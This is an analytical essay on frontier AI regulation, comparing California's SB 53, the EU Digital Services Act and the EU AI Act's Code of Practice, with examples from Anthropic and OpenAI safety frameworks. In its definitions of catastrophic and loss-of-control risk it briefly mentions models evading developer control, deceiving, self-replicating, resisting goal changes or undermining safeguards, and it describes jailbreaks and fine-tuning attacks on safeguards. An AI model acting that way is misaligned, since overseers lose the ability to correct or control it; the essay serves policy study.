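California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes some of these voluntary practices legal duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Only large frontier developers, those whose revenue and that of their affiliates together exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must publish a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents.

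The legislature defined the risk that a framework must address. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
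- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

A framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it takes account of recognised standards, defines capability thresholds, applies mitigations, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using models internally. The developer chooses the content. The Act sets no thresholds and does not require the developer to give outside assessors a particular role. In terms of the four grades, publishing the framework is a required process with ten compulsory headings.

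The law becomes stricter once the developer has published its framework, because the developer must then comply with it. The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, whereas the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is at least 3%. Companies are probably deterred more by the publicity of a lawsuit in which the state quotes their own promises.

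Suppose a developer's framework says that it will not release a model capable of helping novices make biological weapons until outside experts have tried and failed to bypass its safeguards. If the developer skips the test and releases the model anyway, it has violated SB 53. But it could delete the promise before the release. It would have to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days, but it would not have to show that the new version was as safe as the old one. SB 53 would have allowed Anthropic to drop its pause pledge in this way.

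The penalty also gives developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it keeps separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays the critic Nathan Calvin's accusation that the compliance framework is weaker and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Having two documents can be innocent, since the law defines catastrophic risk differently than Anthropic does. Still, a company that moves its more ambitious promises into a voluntary document avoids the main sanction in SB 53.

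SB 53 therefore differs from the voluntary frameworks on the first question, because the legislature names the broad kinds of catastrophe. The developer still chooses the measures. It has to justify any departure from them publicly, but it doesn't need anyone to accept the justification.

New York's frontier model law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adds duties for developers in New York but does not change California's SB 53. Congress could have a larger effect by overriding state law. In October 2026, thezvi discussed a leaked draft of a federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would have overridden significant parts of state law, but it was only a proposal and did not change developers' duties under SB 53.

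### Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act regulates online services in the EU. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users, about a tenth of the population. Like the Code, the Act uses the term "systemic risk", but applies it to the harms that large platforms can cause to society rather than to the capabilities of AI models.

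Article 34 requires each of these companies to assess its systemic risks at least once a year, and before introducing any feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them. The law names four categories:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on elections, civic discourse and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being

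Companies must consider how their recommendation algorithms, content moderation, advertising systems and terms of service influence these risks. They must keep the supporting documents for at least three years. A platform can conclude that a risk is small, but it can't choose to leave elections out of its assessment.

Under Article 35 the company must then adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation measures. The article lists 11 kinds, such as changing the design of the service, adapting its algorithms, verifying users' ages and labelling deepfakes. It introduces them with "may include, where applicable", so they are examples in the sense used for the EU's AI chapter. A video platform worried about teenagers' mental health could choose to change its recommendations, limit notifications at night or do something not on the list, as long as it addresses the risk effectively.

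Under Article 37, an independent auditor reviews the result each year at the company's expense and must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the auditor recommends specific improvements, and the company has a month to adopt a report on how it will implement them. If the company rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any alternative measures. On the third question, this is more demanding than SB 53, because the company has to respond to criticism from someone outside it.

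Because Article 34 prescribes no common format or scoring scale, companies assess their risks differently. In the first reports, published in late 2024, Google covered five services (Search, YouTube, Maps, Play and Shopping) in a single document, while Meta wrote separate reports for Facebook and Instagram. The number of documents is only a rough guide to how thorough the assessments are, but these choices make it hard to compare the risks of YouTube with those of Instagram. Auditors also have less to check a company's method against, because the law does not specify one.

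The European Commission can still reject a poor assessment. In July 2025 it preliminarily found that the online marketplace Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products on its site. The Commission thought Temu had relied on general industry information rather than details about its own marketplace. The Commission's test purchases suggested that shoppers were very likely to come across baby toys and small electronics that broke EU rules. Companies that breach the Act face fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, so platforms run a financial risk if they write a superficial assessment, which AI developers do not under the Seoul commitments.

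### Who should set the test

The best argument for self-assessment is that developers know their models best. They have the training data, the unreleased versions and the records of how employees and customers use each system. A regulator that wrote detailed tests without this knowledge could easily measure the wrong thing. A developer can also correct a bad method within weeks, whereas Ofcom's amendments take more than a year.

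Anthropic's early experience supports this argument. Its first policy set exact rules for testing, including how much computing power to use to draw out a model's full abilities and how large a safety margin to leave below a danger threshold. By October 2024 it had replaced them with more general requirements because specific methods could become outdated and nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence.

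However, the same power to revise lets the company change a test that has become inconvenient. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months. The company explained that frequent deadlines had led to rushed and less thorough testing. That explanation is plausible, and the delay was trivial. But when a company sets its own deadlines, outsiders can't easily tell whether it extended one to improve testing or for its own convenience.

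A more serious example came in February 2026. Anthropic's policy at the time required a detailed safety case for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that this was increasingly difficult to rule out confidently. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had not ignored the problem, but it removed the requirement just as it was becoming harder to show that the requirement did not apply. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August list further changes to two thresholds, including the one that had remained.

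Companies also judge whether they have met their own goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describe a goal to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all participants in its public bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic built an automated system, compared its findings with the bug bounty findings, declared the goal complete in October 2026 and removed it from the Roadmap. Anthropic may well have been right, but Williams and Freund compare this kind of arrangement to a company "grading its own homework" and argue that Anthropic could do more to help independent reviewers establish themselves.

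Anthropic does not defend self-assessment as a permanent solution. Its policy says that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. In November 2026 Amodei called for laws that would require risk assessments and independent testing, and let regulators block both the release and the internal use of a dangerous model.

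A developer knows its model best, which is a good reason to let it design and run many of the tests. This is a much weaker reason to let it decide how much risk is acceptable, because most of the people a mistake would harm are outside the company. A regulator could set that limit without knowing every detail of the model, but it would still face the problem Anthropic had with its biology tests, when it could not tell clearly from the results which side of the limit a model was on.

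## Which risks providers must assess

The EU's safety chapter names only some of the risks that a company has to consider, whereas California's SB 53 and the Digital Services Act both name the kinds of risk to be covered. Under Measure 2.1, every signatory must treat four risks as systemic, however weak its model is in the relevant field. It must also use its own process to look for other systemic risks, but it is allowed to find none.

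### The four compulsory risks

Samwald and colleagues define the four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks come from enabling attacks or accidents. They include making it significantly easier for malicious actors to develop, acquire or use such weapons, or significantly increasing the damage they could do.
- Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.
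- Cyber offence covers enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model might do this by automatically finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them.
- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

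These definitions exclude many ordinary harms. Helping one fraudster write a convincing email to a pensioner, for example, counts as neither cyber offence nor harmful manipulation. Sending personalised falsehoods to millions of voters would count as manipulation, and targeting a single finance minister might too. The CBRN definition is broader in that it covers accidents, which could include those caused by bad advice to a well-meaning scientist working with a dangerous virus.

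A signatory whose model is poor at chemistry must still analyse the CBRN risk, though it can conclude that the risk is low. It must also decide what "significantly" means, because the appendix gives no figure. If a model cut the time a small group needed to plan an attack from six months to four, providers might disagree about whether that was significant.

### The list each signatory writes itself

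For all other risks, signatories start with the five types in Appendix 1.1, taken from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix adds examples, including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, democratic processes and the concentration of power. Signatories "will draw upon" these examples when they compile their lists. A provider could therefore defend leaving privacy off its list after considering it, but would have trouble defending its process if it had never considered privacy at all.

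Signatories must take into account what they know about their own and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. They have to gather most of their evidence themselves, whereas Ofcom publishes a register of risks for online services. Signatories must also consider any relevant information that the AI Office or its Scientific Panel of Independent Experts gives them or publishes. If the AI Office published a study of chatbots and self-harm, for example, signatories would have to consider it.

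Providers then filter the list. Appendix 1.2 treats the three conditions in Article 3 of the Act as essential characteristics, including that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities (those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models). Six further characteristics count towards a risk being systemic, such as whether the harm would happen quickly, be hard to reverse or grow with the number of users. The appendix doesn't specify how many of these six a risk needs, or how to weigh them.

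Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of risk. Fourteen are capabilities, such as long-term planning. Ten are propensities, or behavioural tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. The other 13 concern a model's configuration and circumstances, such as its access to tools or its number of users. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, said he had never seen such good taxonomies of dangerous capabilities and propensities. He founded SaferAI, which rates companies' safety frameworks. The lists should help a conscientious provider find risks it would otherwise have missed, but they do much less to constrain a reluctant one, because the provider itself decides which risks count as systemic.

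### From a risk to an estimate

Once a risk is on the list, the signatory has to do the same work whether the drafters or the company put it there.

Providers start with scenarios, which describe situations in which the harm occurs. Measure 2.2 requires an "appropriate" number of them, in appropriate detail. Campos considers this a major change because almost no AI company except Meta had publicly described the scenarios behind its thresholds. Without a scenario, an outsider can't easily tell whether a threshold is set at the right level.

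Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather background information that does not depend on the particular model. Samwald and colleagues suggest eight methods, from web searches and literature reviews to expert panels and consultations with vulnerable groups. Signatories then use this information and their scenarios for risk modelling under Measure 3.3, which means tracing how the model could lead to the harm.

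Finally, Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of how probable the harm is and how severe it would be. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) calls modelling and estimation a major advance, because companies had typically compared test results with capability thresholds without estimating the risk itself. The estimate may be a number or a single word. The Measure's examples include a score of "moderate" or "critical", and a matrix with entries such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

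The choice between numbers and words affects how much the AI Office can learn. Suppose one provider estimates a 2–5% chance each year that its model will enable a cyberattack costing between €500 million and €2 billion. The expected annual loss is then between €10 million and €100 million, which the AI Office could compare with another provider's figure or with the cost of a safeguard. It could make neither comparison if the provider wrote only "unlikely" and "high". Numbers based on very few past cases can give a false impression of precision, so it was reasonable to allow words in 2025, but words also make it easier for providers to describe a risk favourably.

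The Code gives signatories less choice over method than over format. They must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods for risk modelling and estimation, which may eventually mean quantitative ones. Campos hopes companies will at least give ranges, such as a 1–10% chance of someone misusing a model to kill more than 1,000 people.

| Provision | Grade | What the signatory decides |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the four specified risks (Measure 2.1, Appendix 1.4) | Fixed requirement | How serious each risk is for its model |
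| Compile and filter a list of other risks (Measure 2.1, Appendices 1.1–1.3) | Required process | Which of them, if any, are systemic |
| Privacy, mental health and the other risks mentioned in Appendix 1.1 | Examples that signatories must draw upon | Whether any of them stays on the list |
| Develop scenarios (Measure 2.2) | Required process | Their number, content and detail |
| Gather background information (Measure 3.1) | Required process, with examples of methods | Where to look and how thoroughly |
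| Model the risk (Measure 3.3) | Required process, using state-of-the-art methods | Which method to use and which pathways to examine |
| Estimate probability and severity (Measure 3.4) | Required process, using state-of-the-art methods | Which method to use, and whether to answer in numbers or words |

The table contains no replaceable measures, because the drafters did not name any particular method of analysis that a provider could replace.

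### Cyberattacks and mental health at the same provider

For example, a company whose chatbot has 50 million users in the EU and whose model is good at programming would automatically have cyber offence on its list of risks to assess. One scenario might involve a small criminal group using the model to break into hospitals. The company would study past attacks on hospitals and check what competing models can do. It would then divide the attack into steps, such as finding a flaw, writing the code to exploit it and spreading through the network, and ask which steps the group could not manage without the model. From this it would estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

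A company's Model Report must describe the results of its risk modelling, justify its risk estimate and explain its assumptions about how people will use the model. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. The AI Office can then see how far the company's conclusion depends on the safeguards working.

The Commission has already applied the general duty to models of this kind. Landauro (2026), in *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*, reported that Anthropic and the Commission were discussing models that the company had not yet made available in the EU. A Commission spokesman said the Code obliged Anthropic to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe".

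Suppose some users become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and a few stop seeking medical help. Appendix 1.1 includes public mental health among its examples, so the company has to consider it. But the company could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because people also became attached to older and much weaker chatbots. Being specific to those capabilities is an essential characteristic of a systemic risk, so the company would then not have to write scenarios, model the risk or estimate it.

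The company's argument is plausible but not conclusive. The AI Office could reasonably reply that a more capable model may hold longer and more persuasive conversations, which could make dependence deeper and more common. The Act's definition refers to public health, and if one in 10,000 of the model's 50 million users were seriously harmed, that would be 5,000 people. Under one recital, signatories should also consider the growth in a model's use when they identify risks.

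The company must keep a less detailed record than it does for cyber offence. Its Model Report must describe how it looked for risks of the five types, but no Measure expressly requires it to list the risks it rejected and give a reason for each. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. A decision to exclude mental health would probably count, but the AI Office would have to know to ask for it.

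METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the chapter, is stricter on this point. A company that adopted its wording would promise to publish the specific risks it had considered and its reasons for including or excluding each one.

Even after excluding the risk, the company would have to report a serious incident to the AI Office if its model's involvement led to serious harm to someone's mental health. It would also have to take that incident into account the next time it compiled its list of risks. Enough such reports would make it difficult to exclude the risk again.

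### What company frameworks cover

Before the Code, companies chose which risks to assess, and their choices differed. AI Frontiers found in July 2025 that no company's framework comprehensively covered all four risks specified in the Code. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not address manipulation and dealt only partly with cyber offence, while Meta's framework omitted loss of control. Campos accused the companies of "cherry picking", with the possible exception of Google DeepMind. CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reviewed reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

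Coverage has since become more uniform. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), five companies published fuller frameworks as deadlines in the EU and the United States approached, though the frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. Meta, one of the five, has not signed the Code, so the Code can't be the only cause.

Manipulation is the best test of the Code's own influence, because SB 53 covers the Code's other three risks (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) but not manipulation. When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, its summary did not mention manipulation. By July 2026, Anthropic described the same framework, which it wrote for regulators, as covering all four of the Code's risks. Its voluntary policy, which sets out its own view of best practice, still had thresholds only for chemical and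 biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, and none for manipulation.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's public summary of its Framework under the Code. It names all four risks and defines two of them in almost the same words as Appendix 1.4. OpenAI estimates probability and severity for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but not yet for manipulation. It sets out no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach there "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release often works better against influence operations than testing it beforehand.

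OpenAI has a point about testing, because an influence campaign depends on fake accounts, timing and distribution, which a test of the model alone may not capture. However, Measure 3.4 requires an estimate for every identified risk, which can be qualitative. A company that is unsure how to measure manipulation can still rate the risk "moderate", explain why and describe its uncertainty. OpenAI does not appear to meet this requirement, unless the full version it gives the AI Office contains more.

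Companies can also narrow a compulsory risk by covering only part of it. OpenAI builds its CBRN safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, because it thinks nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. METR's template leaves radiological and nuclear weapons out of its CBRN tier. Both give sensible reasons, but a signatory that relied on them would still have to analyse the nuclear and radiological risks.

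The open-ended search has had less visible effect. OpenAI's public summary lists only the four specified risks, as does Anthropic's description of its compliance framework. Anthropic studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity outside that framework. Neither company's public account suggests that its search added a fifth systemic risk, though the AI Office may have seen longer lists in unpublished Model Reports.

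### Fundamental rights and discrimination

Civil society groups objected to this division while the experts were drafting the Code. They complained that providers must assess catastrophes that may never happen, but can decide for themselves whether discrimination and other violations of fundamental rights count as systemic risks. Assessing each additional risk requires more scenarios, tests and paperwork, so a provider has a financial reason to leave it out. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires large platforms to assess their effects on fundamental rights every year.

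Defenders of the chapter can argue that making all discrimination a compulsory systemic risk would have gone beyond the Act, which the drafters were meant to implement. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Discrimination often isn't, since a small language model or a simple program that sorts job applications can also be biased. Other parts of the Act regulate AI systems used in areas such as recruitment, and ordinary discrimination law still applies.

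This reply justifies leaving ordinary bias off the compulsory list, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The same definition expressly mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, so the legislators evidently thought some of these risks could be systemic. Samwald and colleagues also listed capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" as sources of risk. Specificity doesn't cleanly separate the compulsory risks from the others either, since people used much weaker models to produce propaganda and the drafters still made manipulation compulsory.

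Part of the concern falls within the compulsory track. The definition of harmful manipulation mentions damage to fundamental rights and the exploitation of people on the basis of protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or religion, so a provider has to consider whether someone could use its model to target a minority with tailored deception. But it doesn't have to treat it as a systemic risk that thousands of employers will build recruitment tools on the same model and reject the same kinds of applicant. That harm could spread at scale through the value chain, and it is debatable whether it is specific to advanced capabilities. The drafters could have stayed within the Act's definition of systemic risk and still required providers to give the AI Office written reasons for excluding such a risk.

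## Acceptable risk and safety mitigations

After estimating a risk, a provider must decide whether it is acceptable. Commitments 4 and 5 cover that decision and the related safeguards. They specify the form of the decision, what the provider must write down and what it must do if the risk is too high, but not how much risk is too high. The chapter contains no maximum probability of a catastrophe, no test score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, and no safeguard against misuse that every signatory must install.

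### Risk tiers and safety margins

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory defines "appropriate systemic risk tiers" for each systemic risk and describes them in its Framework. A risk tier is a level of model capability that the signatory uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. For cyber offence, a low tier might be the ability to exploit a known software flaw, and a high tier might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help.

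Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for the tiers. The company must define them in terms of what the model can do, though it may add other metrics, such as risk estimates or the model's behavioural tendencies. The tiers must be measurable. At least one must be above the level the model has reached, so the company has to keep adding tiers as its models improve. Otherwise a model could pass the highest tier, and the company would have no further point at which it had to reconsider.

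Measure 4.1 requires signatories to use tiers for the four specified risks. For any other systemic risk, they may use different criteria if tiers don't suit it. For example, a company that had identified emotional dependence on chatbots as a systemic risk could set a limit on the share of users who show signs of it. Manipulation is one of the specified risks, so OpenAI's lack of tiers for it is hard to defend.

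Much of the rest of the Framework also depends on the tiers. The provider must describe in general terms which safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and explain its assumptions. A range of dates is enough, and providers may use forecasts they have made with others. For example, if a provider expects to pass its next cyber tier in 8 to 14 months, the AI Office knows roughly when to ask whether the safeguards are ready.

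The company must then apply a safety margin in case the real risk is higher than the measured one. The margin must account for the possibility that the model may become more capable after the assessment, that the tests may not have brought out its full abilities, and that people may get around the safeguards. Suppose a company sets a tier at 50% success on a set of hacking tasks and its model scores 42%. If earlier tests understated similar models' scores by about ten points, a margin of eight points would be too small. The chapter gives no figure and requires only that the margin be appropriate for the risk.

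A signatory must judge the overall systemic risk as well as each risk separately. This is sensible, since several risks that are each just below the limit could together be unacceptable. But the chapter gives no method for combining risks as different as a biological attack and mass manipulation, and a convincing one is hard to imagine.

The most demanding part of Measure 4.1 is probably the requirement that the company explain how its use of the tiers "ensures" that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Listing the tiers and reporting that the model is below them isn't enough.

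### The decision to proceed

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Because the rule covers development and use, a company can't avoid it by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff. It also has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. As written, the rule is stricter than the pause pledge Anthropic dropped in February 2026.

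However, the signatory itself decides which risk criteria a model must meet before release and where to set the thresholds.

If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must add safety or security mitigations and repeat the whole assessment before going further. It must also withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". If a model is still below a tier but improving quickly, the company therefore can't wait until the model crosses it to act.

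A provider could raise a tier it found inconvenient without getting approval. It would have to record how and why it had changed the Framework (Measure 1.3) and give the AI Office the new version (Measure 1.4). Unlike SB 53, the Code also requires the Framework to remain at least state of the art and the tiers to remain appropriate, so the AI Office would have grounds to object to a laxer version, though it would be objecting after the provider had made the change.

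Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail, in its Model Report, why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The report must also explain how the company made its decision, whether outsiders had any influence, and under what conditions the justification would no longer hold. A company might write that its reasoning depends on nobody finding a reliable way around its filters. If someone then published one, the company would struggle to argue that its justification still held.

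### Eight kinds of safeguard

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that are appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives eight kinds as examples:

- filtering the training data, for example to remove material that could teach the model bad tendencies
- monitoring and filtering what users ask and what the model answers
- training the model to refuse certain requests or to answer them unhelpfully
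- staging access, for example by starting with vetted users
- offering tools that other people can use to reduce the risk
- techniques that give quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour
- techniques for making groups of AI agents safer, such as ways to identify each agent
- other emerging methods, such as making a model's reasoning transparent or stopping it from undermining its other safeguards

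The eight listed mitigations are at very different stages of development. AI companies have trained models to refuse requests for years, while strong quantitative guarantees for large models are still mostly a research goal. The drafters could list both because neither is compulsory. A signatory could use two of the eight, or other mitigations instead.

The robustness requirement is more restrictive. The Measure mentions two kinds of attack: jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around the safeguards, and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains the model to remove them. It also requires the provider to take account of how it releases the model. A provider can monitor requests and block accounts if users can reach the model only through its servers, but users who can download the model can run it without the filters and train it to stop refusing. A provider that offers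 a dangerous model for download therefore has far fewer safeguards to choose from, although the chapter doesn't prohibit open release.

The word "sufficiently" in Measure 5.1 lets each company decide how robust its safeguards must be. Skilled attackers can get past many safeguards given enough attempts, so requiring perfect protection would have prevented most releases. One provider might aim to resist 40 hours of work by an expert, and another 400. Under Measure 7.3, each would have to describe all its safety mitigations, explain how they fulfil Measure 5.1 and state their limitations.

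Staged access is one way a company might use this freedom. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes how Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to vetted partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. People without formal security training had reportedly used the model to find flaws and build working exploits, and Anthropic wanted to reduce misuse and give defenders time to adapt. Mondaq correctly presents this as the kind of measure the Code suggests, but another signatory with a similar model could have released it to everyone with filters if it could show that the filters were robust enough.

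| Provision | Grade | What the signatory decides |
|---|---|---|
| Define measurable, capability-based tiers for the four specified risks, at least one of them not yet reached (Measure 4.1) | Fixed requirement for the form of the tiers, required process for their content | Where each tier lies and how to measure it |
| Define tiers for other systemic risks (Measure 4.1) | Replaceable measure | Whether other criteria suit the risk better |
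| Apply a safety margin (Measure 4.1) | Required process | Its size |
| Describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when models will pass the next one (Measure 1.1) | Required process | The safeguards, the dates and the forecasting method |
| Proceed only if the risks are acceptable (Measure 4.2) | Fixed requirement | The criteria for "acceptable" |
| Respond to an unacceptable risk (Measure 4.2) | Required process | Which mitigations to add, and whether to restrict or withdraw the model |
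| Implement appropriate and robust safety mitigations (Measure 5.1) | Required process | Which ones to use, and how much robustness is enough |
| The eight kinds of mitigation (Measure 5.1) | Examples | Whether to use any of them |

The rule against proceeding is the chapter's clearest example of a requirement that binds every signatory but has very little fixed content. What it prohibits depends almost entirely on how the tiers are defined.

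### How the industry's standard could rise or stall

What counts as "appropriate" depends partly on what providers accept as best practice, so the standard for tiers and safeguards will follow the industry's behaviour.

The standard for safety mitigations could well rise. Suppose eight providers have models that can carry out serious cyberattacks, and three of them start to vet users before giving them access to the strongest capabilities. The other five can still argue that filters are enough. Once seven providers vet users, the last one has a much weaker argument, because it would have to explain why a precaution that all its competitors take is unsuitable for its own model. Safety researchers can also raise the standard by developing a better defence against jailbreaking, even before any company adopts it.

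The standard could also stop rising or fall. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Three of the four have signed the whole Code. If the leading companies relax the same safeguard at about the same time, each can point to the others as evidence of what providers accept.

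The state-of-the-art requirement only partly protects against lax risk tiers, because it works better for methods than for levels of acceptable risk. Research can show that one filter stops more attacks than another, or that a test misses some of a model's abilities, but it can't show that a 1% annual chance of a major attack is acceptable and 2% is not. However, Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art Framework, and the definition of the state of the art covers governance as well as research and technology. The AI Office could therefore argue that a Framework with much laxer tiers than the strictest in the industry isn't at the forefront of governance. Companies would probably reply that a stricter tier isn't necessarily better.

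One of the chapter's recitals also protects providers that take a different approach. Under this recital, a company that can demonstrate equal or better safety by a more efficient method should count as advancing the state of the art. This prevents best practice from becoming a compulsory list of what the largest companies do.

To apply a peer-based standard, the AI Office has to know what the peers do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with those that leading companies had voluntarily adopted. The comparison is a good starting point, but a company's published commitments may differ from its practice. The AI Office has better evidence because it receives every signatory's unredacted Framework. A signatory can't see its competitors' unpublished documents, so it may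 not know that it has fallen behind until the AI Office tells it.

### Two providers with equally capable models

For example, two providers might test their models on the same 50 simulated company networks. Each model breaks into 20 of them without human help, a success rate of 40%. Both providers add a safety margin of five percentage points and treat the result as 45%. Both plan to release their models to the public.

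Provider A has set its first cyber tier at 25% and its second at 60%, so its model has reached the first tier. At that tier, Provider A's Framework requires real-time monitoring and identity checks for anyone who wants help with exploits. With these in place, Provider A determines that the risk is acceptable.

Provider B has set its tiers at 50% and 75%. Its model has reached neither, so it relies on training the model to refuse harmful requests. Provider B also determines that the risk is acceptable.

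Both providers' tiers take the form that Measure 4.1 requires, because they are measurable and based on capabilities, and each provider has at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. Each provider must justify its tiers in its Framework, describe the safeguards for each one and estimate when its models will pass the next. The wording of the last duty fits Provider B badly, because none of its models has reached a tier, but the sensible reading is that it should estimate when one will reach 50%. In its Model Report, each provider must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would change that conclusion. This is harder for Provider B, which has to explain why a model that can break into almost half of the test networks needs no special protection.

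Provider B might have a good answer. Perhaps the simulated networks have no security staff, and the model fails against real networks because someone notices the intrusion. The AI Office could ask for evidence of that. It could also ask why a five-point margin is large enough, since models often perform much better with improved tools. If Provider B had to double its margin to ten points, its model would reach the first tier without any change to the tiers. The AI Office could also question whether refusal training alone is robust enough under Measure 5.1.

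Provider A's Framework would help the AI Office ask these questions, but it wouldn't settle them. The tier one company has chosen isn't yet what providers generally accept as best. A lower tier also doesn't guarantee a safer model. If Provider A's identity checks were easy to fool and Provider B's refusals were very hard to get around, Provider B's model might be safer.

To find Provider B in breach, the AI Office would have to show that the provider's criteria were not appropriate. The fact that 50 is more than 25 would not be enough. To build its case, the AI Office can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act and test the model under Article 92. It can also request corrective measures under Article 93. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. One set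 concerned safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients but reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that access to documents isn't enough. In her view, the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces against and can't easily compare them. She says companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She is right about comparability. The two providers above are easy to compare only because they used the same 50 networks, which the chapter doesn't require. She somewhat overstates the lack of disclosure for signatories, who have to justify their criteria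 and describe how they decided to proceed. But a company could do both without identifying every choice that affected the result, such as its decision to stop testing after two weeks.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's tiers in 2026

Companies mostly define their risk tiers in words. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 companies' policies, found that most describe dangerous levels of capability and check model evaluation results against them.

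The April 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for cyber risk. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Both levels require strong safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development.

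In February 2026, OpenAI took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to limit the full capabilities to a small group of testers. Under OpenAI's policy, the Critical level requires the company to have stronger safeguards but not to stop, and the tiers in the EU's chapter can work in the same way.

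Astra also shows why the chapter requires a tier that the model hasn't reached. The 2025 version of OpenAI's policy has no cyber level above Critical. If OpenAI uses the same scale in the Framework it gives the AI Office, it now has to add a higher tier to comply with Measure 4.1.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns help with known kinds of weapon, and its CB-2 threshold concerns help with novel ones. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card (a public report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, because a model can help a well-funded group a great deal without enabling it to create a new kind of weapon. But the company's conclusion depends on where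 it sets the boundary between significant help and the help that CB-2 describes.

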